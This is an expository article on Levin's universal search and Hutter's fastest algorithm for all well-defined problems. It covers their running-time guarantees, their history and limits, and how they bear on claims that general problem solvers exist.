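# Levin's universal search and Hutter's fastest algorithm as arguments that general problem solvers exist

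## Levin's universal search: how it works and what it guarantees

Levin search, or universal search, is a procedure for solving any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Leonid Levin announced it in 1973. The procedure runs all computer programs side by side, giving short programs a larger share of the time than long ones. It checks whatever they print and stops at the first correct answer. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time that the best program for the problem would take, even if nobody has written that program.

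Almost thirty years later, Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, extended Levin's simpler result to problems whose answers can't be checked quickly. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter and other AI researchers cite the two theorems as proof that general problem solvers exist. Critics answer that the constants in both theorems are so large that the proof has no bearing on any machine people could build. Much of the dispute is about exactly what the theorems guarantee.

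### Problems with checkable answers

A program here is a finite string of bits, and l(p) is the number of bits in program p. A *universal machine* is a fixed computer that can run any such program; a laptop with unlimited memory would qualify. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves that switching between two suitable machines, or between languages such as LISP and Python, changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. A machine is unsuitable if it wastes bits, for instance by accepting input only as long runs of 1s.

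Levin search applies to *inversion problems*, in which we have an x and a function g that a computer can evaluate quickly, and want a y such that g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers greater than 1, and for x = 8051 the answer is the pair 83 and 97. Finding the pair takes some work, but checking it takes one multiplication. The procedure that checks an answer is called the *verifier*. Many other tasks have this form. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, mention writing code that must pass given tests and proving a theorem with a proof checker. Levin search does not apply to tasks without a quick verifier.

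The guarantee holds up to a *constant factor*, a number that multiplies the running time and does not depend on the problem instance (in factoring, the number x). If one program takes n² steps on an instance of n bits and another takes 300n², the second is 300 times slower for every n. A program that takes 2^n steps is not within any constant factor of the first, because the ratio grows without limit. An *additive constant* is a number of extra steps that is the same for every instance. A method is *asymptotically optimal* if it is as fast as any competitor on large enough instances, ignoring constants.

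### From two programs to all programs

Hutter (2007) explains the idea in *Algorithmic Information Theory* with two candidate algorithms, A and B. If both might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster, we can run them in parallel on one machine, each at half speed, and stop as soon as either outputs the answer. The total time is twice that of the faster algorithm. This slowdown is often minor, since the running times of A and B may differ by far more than a factor of 2.

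If a hundred candidate programs ran at equal speed, each would run 100 times slower than it would alone. Infinitely many programs cannot have equal shares, because the shares are fractions of one machine's time and must sum to at most 1, and any equal share above zero would eventually exceed that total. Levin search instead gives program p the share 2^-l(p), so a 2-bit program gets a quarter of the time and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024.

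If every bit string counted as a program, these shares would sum to more than 1. The four strings of 2 bits would each get a quarter, which already makes 1, and the eight strings of 3 bits would add another 1. The search therefore uses only a *prefix-free* set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. Suppose we feed bits to the machine by tossing a fair coin. The probability that the tosses begin with a program p is 2^-l(p), which is also p's share. The tosses can't begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities, and hence the shares, sum to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

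Most of the programs are useless. Some never halt and some, in Hutter's example, just print "Hello World". So the search runs the verifier on every output and discards any that fail.

The bound on the running time now takes one step. Program p runs at 2^-l(p) of full speed. If it needs time⁺(p, x) steps to produce a correct answer for x, including the time to check that answer, then it has finished by the time the whole machine has made 2^l(p) times as many steps:

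time of Levin search on x ≤ 2^l(p) × time⁺(p, x)

The inequality holds for every successful program p, so the tightest bound comes from the p that makes the right-hand side smallest. Since l(p) does not depend on x, 2^l(p) is a constant factor, though usually an enormous one.

Other ways of dividing the time also give constant factors, but worse ones. In his 2002 paper Hutter discusses a variant by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi in which the first program on a list runs at every second step, the second program at every second step of those left over, and so on. The k-th program then runs about 2^k times slower than it would alone. If the list contains all bit strings in order of length, a 20-bit program comes after the millionth place, so its factor would exceed 2^1,000,000, compared with 2^20 (about a million) in Levin search. Even so, the variant is only a constant factor slower than Levin search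 on every problem because, as Hutter explains, Levin search is itself a program on the list.

### Running the search on one computer

No physical machine can run infinitely many programs at once. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, therefore give the procedure in phases. The search has a time limit T, which starts at 2 and doubles from one phase to the next. In each phase the search

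1. takes all programs of at most log₂ T bits, in order of length;
2. runs each of them from its beginning for at most 2^-l(p) × T steps;
3. checks any output, and stops if the answer is correct;
4. otherwise doubles T and starts again.

Chedid (2017) bounds the running time in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, following a proof by Ray Solomonoff. By Kraft's inequality, a phase with limit T takes at most T steps. All the phases up to and including that one take at most 2 + 4 + … + T = 2T − 2 steps, so restarting every program in each phase at most doubles the running time. Program p is allowed 2^-l(p) × T steps in a phase and needs time⁺(p, x) steps, so it succeeds no later than the first phase in which T is at least 2^l(p) × time⁺(p, x). If T equals this value exactly, the total is below 2^(l(p)+1) × time⁺(p, x), which is Chedid's bound. However, T takes only powers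 of 2 and may overshoot by almost another factor of 2, so the version in phases is only guaranteed to take less than four times the ideal bound.

The calculation leaves out the time spent simulating the programs and switching between them. Achille and Soatto explicitly require the universal machine to run each program with a slowdown that does not depend on the input.

### Why a longer program can finish first

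Suppose two programs solve a given instance. Program A is 2 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, and program B is 4 bits long and needs 10. Both step counts include checking the solution. A gets a quarter of the time and would finish at about step 4,000 of the search, while B gets a sixteenth and finishes at about step 160. In the version with phases, B succeeds when T = 256, where its allowance is 16 steps, and A would not succeed until T = 4,096. B finishes first because it needs a hundredth as many steps as A, which outweighs getting a quarter as much time.

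Short programs thus have an advantage, but speed can outweigh it. The base-2 logarithm of 2^l(p) × t, where t is the running time, is l(p) + log₂ t, so one extra bit of program length adds as much to this sum as doubling the running time. The sum is 2 + 9.97 = 11.97 for A and 4 + 3.32 = 7.32 for B. The *Kt complexity* of an answer is the smallest such sum among all programs that produce the answer from x. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) also counts checking time in t. If no other program that produces B's answer has a smaller sum, that answer has a Kt complexity of about 7.3.

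In roughly 2^k steps, Levin search generates and checks every candidate answer whose Kt complexity is at most k. It therefore goes through the candidates in order of Kt, whereas ordinary exhaustive search goes through them in order of length. These orders can be very different. A very short program can write out a string of a million zeros. It takes somewhat more than a million steps, but Kt counts only the logarithm of the running time, which is about 20. A typical string of 100 random bits has no program much shorter than 100 bits, so the search reaches the million zeros long before it reaches the random string. Levin gives the example of proofs, where a short proof may be much harder to find than a long one.

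Any answer also has a program that contains it and prints it. This program is only slightly longer than the answer, so Levin search can never be much slower than trying all answers one by one. Because the search also runs these printing programs, the first program to finish may give the right answer for this x but fail on other inputs.

Kt is computable, unlike the more familiar *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, which is the length of its shortest program regardless of running time. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, treats it as more important that Kt measures how hard a single instance of an inversion problem is for universal search. Levin remarks that one can ask how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's theorem, for example, whereas the usual theory deals only with whole families of problems.

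The bound compares Levin search with other programs and does not set an absolute speed. If some program factors every number in a time that grows only as a power of the number of digits, then Levin search does too, and one could start it today without knowing that program. If every factoring program is slow, Levin search is slow as well. Trakhtenbrot (1984) points out in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* that the optimality covers only those x for which an answer exists. When there is none, the search as described here never stops. Juris Hartmanis asked whether any algorithm is optimal in both cases, which Trakhtenbrot lists as an open question.

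### How the theorem came into print

Levin described how he came to universal search in a 2021 talk at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and in a 2022 article based on it. In the 1950s, Soviet mathematicians were debating whether exhaustive search was avoidable. Sergey Yablonsky published what he believed was a proof that one problem required it. Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet probability theorist, rejected this interpretation because the proof covered only one type of algorithm. Kolmogorov, and independently Solomonoff, later used a universal machine to define the information in a string. Levin, Kolmogorov's student, saw that a similar construction gives an optimal algorithm for a tiling problem. It also gives one for every other search problem, because they all reduce to tiling.

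By Levin's account, Kolmogorov found the optimality too abstract for the issue at hand. He was much more interested in the side remark that everything reduces to tiling, and wanted Levin to publish that. Levin held back because he hoped to reduce search problems to something more popular with mathematicians, and he spent years on graph isomorphism and similar questions without success. Then he got into trouble with the Communist authorities, and friends urged him to publish everything while he still could. He submitted several papers in 1972, and Kolmogorov agreed that one of them could include the optimal search.

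*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) fills two pages of a Soviet journal. Most of it concerns six problems and the theorem that if any search problem is hard, these six are. This is Levin's version of what is now the theory of NP-completeness, which Stephen Cook and Richard Karp developed independently in North America. Universal search appears near the end as Theorem 2, a single sentence stating that every search problem has an algorithm whose time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term that is at most a power of the length of x. Levin adds that one can prove this for a graph-based model of computation due to Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky. The paper contains no algorithm, no proof and no factor 2^l(p). In *The Levin Translation* (2024), a blog post about translating the paper with an AI model, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that Russian papers of the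 time were famous for having no proofs.

Trakhtenbrot, who was in Novosibirsk when Levin presented the results there in 1972, thought that Theorem 2 never got the attention it deserved. He blamed the excitement over the six problems and the lack of a description of the algorithm. His group never learned how Levin's algorithm worked, and the Soviet researcher Sazonov published a different one in 1980. Levin describes searching in order of increasing Kt in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), a reissue of his 1984 paper. Achille and Soatto credit the two-page 1973 paper with a sketch of the construction, but it doesn't contain one. They refer readers to Solomonoff for the detailed proof.

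## Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems

Levin search filters out useless programs by checking their answers, so it needs a quick verifier. Many problems don't have one. For example, if a program's answer is that no assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, nobody knows a quick way to check it. Hutter's algorithm, M_p*, checks the programs instead of the answers. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the program with the best proven time.

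Hutter presented a first version, *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2001), at two workshops, and the journal paper followed in 2002. On his website, Hutter quotes a reviewer who called it "an excellent result, unexpected".

### What the theorem guarantees

The construction starts from p*, which may be a program that solves the problem slowly, or just a formal specification of the correct answer for each x. Problems that nobody can specify precisely are outside the theorem. Now take any program p for which two facts have proofs: p gives the same answers as p* on every x, and p never runs for more than t_p(x) steps. The *time bound* t_p is itself a program, which takes x and returns a number of steps. Hutter proves that

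time of M_p* on x ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time(t_p, x) + c_p

Here time(t_p, x) is the number of steps needed to compute the bound, and d_p and c_p are constants that depend on p but not on x. The inequality holds for every such p, and nobody needs to know p, its time bound or the proofs in advance.

Levin search's time bound has a factor of 2^l(p) because nothing distinguishes program p from the others until its answer passes the check. M_p* can give most of its computing time to a single program once it has found a proof about that program. Finding the proof may take extremely long, but the proof covers all inputs, so the time spent finding it is the same for every x and appears in the additive constant c_p.

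An exponential factor remains in d_p, but it multiplies only the time needed to compute the bound. For many practical algorithms this time is tiny. If the bound is 2n³, computing it takes only about log² n steps.

Some programs have a correctness proof but no bound that a computer can evaluate quickly. Hutter's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For such a program we can still use its running time as the bound, which we compute by running it and counting steps. This takes as long as the program does, so the guarantee weakens to (5 + d_p) times the running time, plus c_p, and M_p* then has a huge constant factor, like Levin search.

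### The three processes

M_p* runs three processes in parallel, each with a fixed share of the time.

- **Process A (10%)** lists all proofs in a fixed formal system, in order of length. If a valid proof ends with the statement that p agrees with p* on all inputs and that t_p bounds its running time, A adds the pair (p, t_p) to a list.
- **Process B (10%)** evaluates all the time bounds on the list for the given x. It runs them in parallel and gives each pair the share 2^-(l(p)+l(t_p)) of its time, as in Levin search. It keeps a record of the smallest bound so far and the program that goes with it.
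- **Process C (80%)** runs the program with the smallest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the start of each phase it picks the best program again and runs it from the beginning. When a program halts, C prints the answer and stops all three processes.

C needs no verifier, because it runs only p* and programs with correctness proofs. It uses the time bounds to choose among these programs. If it ran them all in parallel, each would get only a small share of the time, which would bring back the large factor in Levin's search. The short early phases keep C from spending too long on a slow program before A and B have found a better one.

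### Where the 5 and the constants come from

There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of at most l bits. Checking one takes on the order of l² steps, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines. A has a tenth of the machine, so it finds the proof about p by the time

T_A = 10 × 2^(l(proof)+1) × O(l(proof)²)

The notation O(l(proof)²) stands for at most some fixed multiple of l(proof)². B also has a tenth of the machine, and it gives t_p only the share 2^-(l(p)+l(t_p)) of that. It has therefore computed t_p(x) by the time

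T_B = T_A + 10 × 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) × time(t_p, x)

From then on, the smallest recorded bound is at most t_p(x). If C's current phase is already about that long, C finishes in this phase or the next, and Hutter shows that the total time is then at most 4T_B. Otherwise, C keeps doubling the phase length until a phase is longer than the bound. That phase is at most twice as long as the bound, and all the phases together take less than twice as long as the last one, so C makes at most 4 × t_p(x) steps. C's steps are 80% of the total, so the total is at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

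The factor of 5 is only an upper limit, because this calculation counts the whole last phase, whereas C stops as soon as the program halts. Suppose the bound is 1,024 steps and the program takes all of them. The 1,024-step phase is just too short, because a program must halt in fewer steps than the phase has. C has taken 2,047 steps by the end of that phase, and the program halts 1,024 steps into the next one. C has then taken 3,071 steps and the whole machine about 3,839, or about 3.75 times the bound.

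Adding the two cases gives 4T_B + 5 × t_p(x), and from this we can read off the constants:

d_p = 40 × 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

c_p = 40 × 2^(l(proof)+1) × O(l(proof)²)

So c_p doubles with each additional bit in the proof. But process A doesn't depend on x. If we need answers for many inputs, we can save its state and resume from there, so we spend the time c_p only once.

The calculation assumes that the machine can simulate programs and switch between them without losing time. On a machine that does one thing at a time, Hutter would run everything in rounds, each twice as long as the last. This makes A and B up to 4 times slower but does not slow down C, so it changes the other constants but not the factor of 5.

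### Can the factor be smaller than 5?

In the 2002 paper, Hutter reduces the factor to 4 + ε, for any ε > 0, by giving C a larger share of the time, but c_p and d_p then grow in proportion to 1/ε. He writes that he could not reduce the factor further. Schmidhuber nevertheless gives it as 1 + ε in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, citing a personal communication from Hutter in 2002, and repeats the figure in *Goedel Machines* and *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Hutter's web page for his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) also states 1 + ε, without a derivation.

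The figure is attainable with a small change to C. Suppose C never restarts its current program and switches to a new one only if the new bound is smaller than the number of steps the current program may still need. Once B has computed t_p(x), C is at most t_p(x) steps away from an answer, and later switches can only reduce this number. If C gets a share 1/(1 + ε) of the time, the machine needs at most (1 + ε) × t_p(x) further steps. The constants again grow in proportion to 1/ε.

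Chedid's 2017 variation would be a much bigger improvement, because it is supposed to remove the additive constant. It works in phases and doubles a time limit t after each one. In each phase it goes through all proofs of at most log₂ t bits and evaluates the time bounds they provide. It then runs the program with the smallest bound for at most t steps. Chedid claims a running time of O(l(f)²) × t_p(x), where f is the proof that led to the program.

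The claimed bound can't be right. Suppose that the shortest useful proof has 1,000 bits and that the program it leads to needs 100 steps on x. The bound is then 100 million steps, times a fixed constant. But the search doesn't check any 1,000-bit proof until t reaches 2^1,000. Chedid's derivation doesn't remove the additive constant, because it assumes that the search stops at some t no larger than t_p(x), which is impossible unless t_p(x) is at least 2^l(f).

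The derivation also underestimates the time needed to check proofs. It uses the length of f as the length of every proof, though the search checks proofs of up to log₂ t bits. With the correct length, the same calculation gives a time on the order of t × (log t)² for each phase, which exceeds t by more than a constant factor. Hutter's algorithm avoids this problem because proof search never takes more than a tenth of the time.

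### Problems that have no fastest program

Hutter's theorem about the fastest program for every problem seems to contradict Manuel Blum's 1967 *speed-up theorem*, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. For example, there is a function such that for every program that computes it in t steps, another program needs only about log t steps on all but finitely many inputs. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end. Hutter notes that the programs in such a sequence keep getting longer, and that no algorithm can generate the sequence.

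M_p* also computes this function, so by Blum's theorem some program q is exponentially faster than M_p* on large inputs. If q had a correctness proof in the formal system, M_p* would be at most a constant factor slower than q, plus an additive constant, even if q had no quickly computable time bound. This would contradict q's exponential speedup, so q has no such proof. M_p* is therefore fastest, up to constants, only compared with programs that have correctness proofs. Blum's theorem shows that no algorithm could be fastest for all well-defined problems without some restriction of this kind.

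Hutter considers this restriction weak in practice, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually also prove that it works, and can often prove a good time bound. But the restriction is severe for the functions in Blum's theorem, since correct programs exist that are vastly faster than M_p*.

### The fastest program is among the shortest

Hutter's second theorem shows that a fast program for a function need not be much longer than the shortest one, even though one might expect speed to require many special tricks and heavy compression to make a program slow. Let p′ be the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*. The theorem states that some program for this function is at most a fixed number of bits longer than p′ and has the same guaranteed speed as M_p*.

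To prove this, we use p′, however slow it is, as the starting point of Hutter's algorithm, which gives M_p′. The code for the three processes adds a fixed number of bits, and the running time satisfies the same inequality as before with slightly different constants. Among programs with proofs, a longer program can therefore be faster by a constant factor or a fixed number of steps, but it can't improve the order of growth.

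Hutter restricts the theorem to provably equivalent programs because no algorithm can even approximate the length of the shortest program for a given function. Such an algorithm would have to decide whether two programs agree on all inputs, which is impossible in general. The length of p′ can be approximated, because a search through all proofs will find shorter and shorter programs until it reaches p′, though we may never know that it has.

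The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that M_p* is not itself provably equivalent to p*. M_p* accepts every proof in its formal system. If the system were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that a program which always prints 0 solves the problem in one step. A proof inside the system that M_p* is always correct would therefore also prove that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. So Hutter's argument that M_p* is correct comes from outside the system, and process A will never add M_p* to its own list.

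### Hutter's example: matrix multiplication

Hutter illustrates his first theorem with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations, so 2n³ is a valid time bound. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes at most c × n^2.81 operations for some constant c. If we give M_p* only the standard method, it needs at most 5c × n^2.81 operations plus lower-order terms. As Hutter says, nobody would use M_p* for this, because Strassen's method is already known. The theorem becomes interesting for problems whose best method we don't know.

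Hutter chose this example partly because he thought it unsuitable for Levin search. As far as he knew, checking a product took at least on the order of n^2.81 operations, about as long as computing it. But Rūsiņš Freivalds had published a much faster randomised test in 1977. To check whether C is the product of A and B, we pick a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 6n² operations, and a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2.

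Levin search tests many wrong answers, so some might pass by luck. We can make this unlikely by testing the output of each program p, say, l(p) + 20 times. A wrong output then passes with probability at most 2^-(l(p)+20). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities sum to at most 2^-20, about one in a million. The number of tests does not depend on n, and just writing down the product takes n² steps. Levin search is therefore within a constant factor of the fastest program here too, if we accept a small risk of error. Hutter's objection holds only for verifiers that never err, although Levin search still has its factor of 2^l(p). A yes-or-no question, such as whether a logical formula can be satisfied, is a better example of a problem without a known quick verifier.

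In 2002 Hutter could not rule out a matrix multiplication method that takes only d × n² log n operations for some constant d. If such a method and the required proofs existed, M_p* would be guaranteed to take at most 5d × n² log n operations plus a constant. Whether such a method exists depends on the exponent of matrix multiplication. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines this exponent as the infimum of all powers ρ for which some method needs only O(n^ρ) arithmetic operations. Many researchers expected it to be 2. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that it is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4.

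The November result also gives a bound for each matrix size. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that for every n of at least 2, an arithmetic circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. An *arithmetic circuit* is a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. The bound exceeds n² log₂ n once n is above about 4 million. Multiplying n² log₂ n by a larger constant d only raises that threshold, so no arithmetic circuits can stay within d × n² log₂ n operations for every n.

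Whether this settles Hutter's question depends on how we count steps, and his paper offers two options. In the main one, the entries are real numbers and each arithmetic operation takes one unit of time. The circuits count steps the same way, so the method Hutter had in mind does not exist if programs only do arithmetic on the entries. If programs could also round numbers in one step, they could pack a row of integers into the digits of one very large number. A single multiplication could then replace n multiplications, and about n² operations would be enough to compute the whole product.

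Hutter suggests that the entries could instead be single bits, to avoid such problems with large numbers. The question is still open in this case. A program that works on bits corresponds to a Boolean circuit, and nobody has proved the lower bound for Boolean circuits, as Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Gasarch reports that informed people expect it to hold there too.

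*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives, for every γ > 0, an explicit algorithm that multiplies integer matrices with O(n^(9/4+γ)) arithmetic operations. Each algorithm has a correctness proof and an easily computed time bound. Hutter's theorem covers such algorithms whether or not anyone knows them, so it already covered these in 2002. With unit-cost arithmetic, M_p* has therefore always had an exponent of at most 9/4, even when given only the standard method.

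Nobody could have learned the exponent from M_p*, though. Hutter's theorem, like Levin's, only compares the speed of M_p* with that of other programs. Running M_p* would produce only the product of two matrices, and timing it would not have helped, because the additive constant would hide the growth rate for any matrices that people could store.

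## The argument that a general problem solver exists, and what it leaves out

Levin's and Hutter's theorems are about running time. Schmidhuber, Hutter and others draw a further conclusion from them, namely that a general problem solver exists. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any class of problems that the theorems cover. Some program p solves these problems at a certain speed, whether or not anyone has written p.
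2. One short, fixed procedure solves the same problems as fast as p, up to constants, and we can write this procedure without knowing p.
3. So a general problem solver exists, and what remains is to make it efficient.

Step 2 is a theorem. Step 3 depends on how much the word "general" covers and on whether we can ignore the constants.

### Who makes the argument

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. Users had to supply the possible steps for each task, and the program was not guaranteed to succeed. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, treats it as the first in a long series of mostly heuristic methods, which use rules of thumb that often work but are unproven. He thinks researchers chose such methods because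 the theoretically optimal ones seemed to need far too much computation or were not computable at all. He presents Levin search and Hutter's algorithm as part of a newer, provably optimal alternative.

The claim is bolder in Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2006), where the section on Hutter's algorithm is headed "Computable, Asymptotically Optimal General Problem Solver". Schmidhuber writes that AI research can be convincing either by building a system that solves a previously unsolved problem or by proving that an algorithm is optimal for an important class of problems. A better heuristic may replace the system within a year, but the theorem is permanent. He calls AI's transition from heuristics to a formal science the most important recent event in the field, though he admits he is biased. Neural networks have since succeeded mostly by solving previously unsolved problems,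 not through proofs of optimality. As Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), we don't really know why they are so powerful.

Hutter writes that his fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems grew out of his work on ideal agents. His model AIXI describes an agent that receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. The agent predicts the results of its actions using all computable environments that fit its experience, with more weight on those that have short programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*, Hutter calls this a formal solution to the problem of AI, meaning a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the solution. No computer can run AIXI, so he also constructed a computable version, AIXItl, which does at least as well as any agent limited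 to programs of l bits and t steps per decision.

AIXItl and M_p* both use proofs to choose among programs. AIXItl searches for proofs that a program never overestimates the reward it will earn. For each decision, it runs all programs that have such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. There are up to about 2^l of these programs and each runs for t steps, so a decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. M_p* uses proofs to verify time bounds instead, and chooses the program with the lowest bound. Both guarantees cover only programs that have the required proof.

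Achille and Soatto adapt the argument to AI agents based on large language models. Such a model writes out its reasoning piece by piece, and each piece is partly random, so they treat the model as a random process rather than a fixed program. The prompt is the starting state, the trained model determines the probability of each next step, and every chain of reasoning is one possible path to an answer. The average length of these paths is a useless measure of how long the model needs, so they define a substitute called *proper time*. They use it to extend Levin's guarantee to language models and conclude that such models can power universal solvers. This is again an existence result, and it doesn't show that any current agent is close to optimal.

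### What the theorems add to universality and brute force

It is easy to show that a general solver exists for problems with checkable answers, because we can try all possible answers until one passes the check. Achille and Soatto point out that one could prove theorems this way without ever studying mathematics.

Levin's theorem adds a guarantee about speed. Suppose the answer has 100 bits, and a 30-bit program finds and checks it in 1,000 steps. Trying all answers may take 2^100 attempts, or about 10^30. Levin search, run in phases, takes fewer than 4 × 2^30 × 1,000 steps, or about 4 × 10^12. If the answer has 200 bits and the same program needs 2,000 steps, there are about 10^60 possible answers, but the bound for Levin search only doubles.

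Universality is an even weaker property than being able to solve problems by brute force. A universal machine can run any program, but universality alone doesn't give us a way to find the right program or a limit on how long the search will take. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, relied on universality, not on Levin's or Hutter's theorem, in a dispute with Yann LeCun in December 2025. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, had dismissed the whole concept of general intelligence on a podcast. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued from Turing machines that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

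### No-free-lunch theorems

Achille and Soatto admit that a solver nearly as fast as the best specialist on every task sounds too good to be true, and that one might expect it to violate a "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known theorems of this kind in 1997. The theorems cover search methods that look up the values of an unknown function one point at a time. All such methods that never repeat a point do equally well on average over all possible functions on a finite set.

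Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 boxes. Whatever order we choose, we open 500.5 boxes on average. Levin search can't improve on this, but neither can any other program, so its guarantee still holds. If the prize is always in box 7, a very short program finds it at once, and Levin search soon runs that program. Levin's theorem compares programs on one problem, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems compare averages over all functions. Most of those functions have no description much shorter than a complete table of their values, so no program could exploit any pattern in them.

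The two kinds of theorem also make different assumptions about what information the solver has. Wolpert and Macready's searcher can only look up values. In an inversion problem, a program can use the definition of g. A factoring program, for example, can use number theory instead of testing pairs of numbers one by one.

One can also question whether all functions should count equally. Tom Everitt, Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2014 that some search methods do better than others on average if functions with short descriptions get more weight, and they proved limits on how large this advantage can be. This result is still about averages, and Levin's theorem does not depend on it.

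### Yes-or-no questions

For many yes-or-no questions, only one of the two answers has a quick verifier. Levin search can find an assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula, but an unsatisfiable formula has no such assignment to find.

We could search for proofs of unsatisfiability instead, because the time a computer needs to check a proof grows only modestly with the proof's length. Levin search would then be as fast as any program that produces such proofs, up to a constant factor. But its speed would depend on the *proof system*, the rules for what counts as a proof. For example, formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing are unsatisfiable. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that their shortest proofs grow exponentially with n in resolution, a simple system that underlies many solvers. In some stronger systems, the proofs grow only as a power of n. A search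 for resolution proofs is therefore far slower on these formulas than the best programs.

In 1989, Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed when this dependence can be avoided, if we allow a polynomial slowdown instead of a constant factor. They proved that some algorithm recognises unsatisfiable formulas as fast as every other correct algorithm, up to that slowdown, if and only if there is an optimal proof system, meaning one into which we can quickly translate the proofs of any other system. They did not settle whether such a system exists.

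Hutter's algorithm, M_p*, answers both "yes" and "no", but it doesn't settle the question either. It is guaranteed to keep up only with programs that have correctness proofs in one formal system, whereas Krajíček and Pudlák's optimal algorithm would have to keep up with every correct program.

### Missing proofs and missing specifications

Requiring correctness proofs can exclude useful programs as well as the strange functions in Blum's theorem. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is correct if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. M_p* could use this test only if its formal system contained a proof that the test is correct, even if the test had given correct answers for years.

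A problem without a precise specification is a harder case, because there is nothing to prove. Hutter gives satisfiability, combinatorial puzzles and the digits of π as examples of well-specified problems. He writes that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified ones. That seems to exclude translating a poem well or giving good advice, unless someone first defines what a good result is.

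One reply is to replace the specification with a reward. Hutter argues on his web page that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function, and Schmidhuber writes that a reward function can encode any formal problem. But somebody still has to provide the reward. Hutter says that, apart from special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance.

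Maximising reward also requires prediction, which the two search theorems don't cover. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber illustrates this with an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box contains 2^n, but the agent doesn't know this. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials, so a good search over past results returns the rule "open the left box". In trial 10, the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024. A good learner would have recognised the pattern and switched to the right box. AIXI can do this in principle because it predicts future rewards, whereas Levin search and M_p* only solve the problem they are given.

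Achille and Soatto accept a similar limit. They say that most real problems require both learning from data and reasoning about the case at hand, and they don't cover problems in which the reward itself must be learned. Even when the reward is known, if it is a score with no pass mark, we can't tell when a search has found the best answer, or whether a better one would be worth the extra time. Achille and Soatto show that an optimal stopping rule exists if we can forecast how much the score will improve with more searching.

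### When every program is slow: P versus NP

Since both theorems only compare speeds, their value depends on what fast programs exist, and for a huge class of problems nobody knows.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the input length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that we can check in polynomial time. Fortnow's example of an NP problem is whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but there are too many groups to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. The P versus NP problem asks whether the two classes are equal.

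Levin search turns the question of whether P = NP into a question about a single program that we can already write. If P = NP, some program decides satisfiability in polynomial time. We can use it to find a satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each choice that the rest of the formula is still satisfiable. This also takes polynomial time, so Levin search does too on every satisfiable formula. Conversely, suppose that Levin search always finds satisfying assignments within some polynomial number of steps. We could then run it for that many steps and answer "no" if it has found nothing, which would prove that P = NP.

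If P = NP, Levin's search is already a polynomial-time method for finding satisfying assignments, though it may be too slow to use. To answer "no" when no such assignment exists, we would also need to know when to stop searching. Hutter's algorithm could give that answer if its formal system proved that some polynomial-time program for satisfiability is correct.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Most computer scientists think P ≠ NP (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). In late November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof of this was not far off. Fortnow disagreed a week later and does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines.

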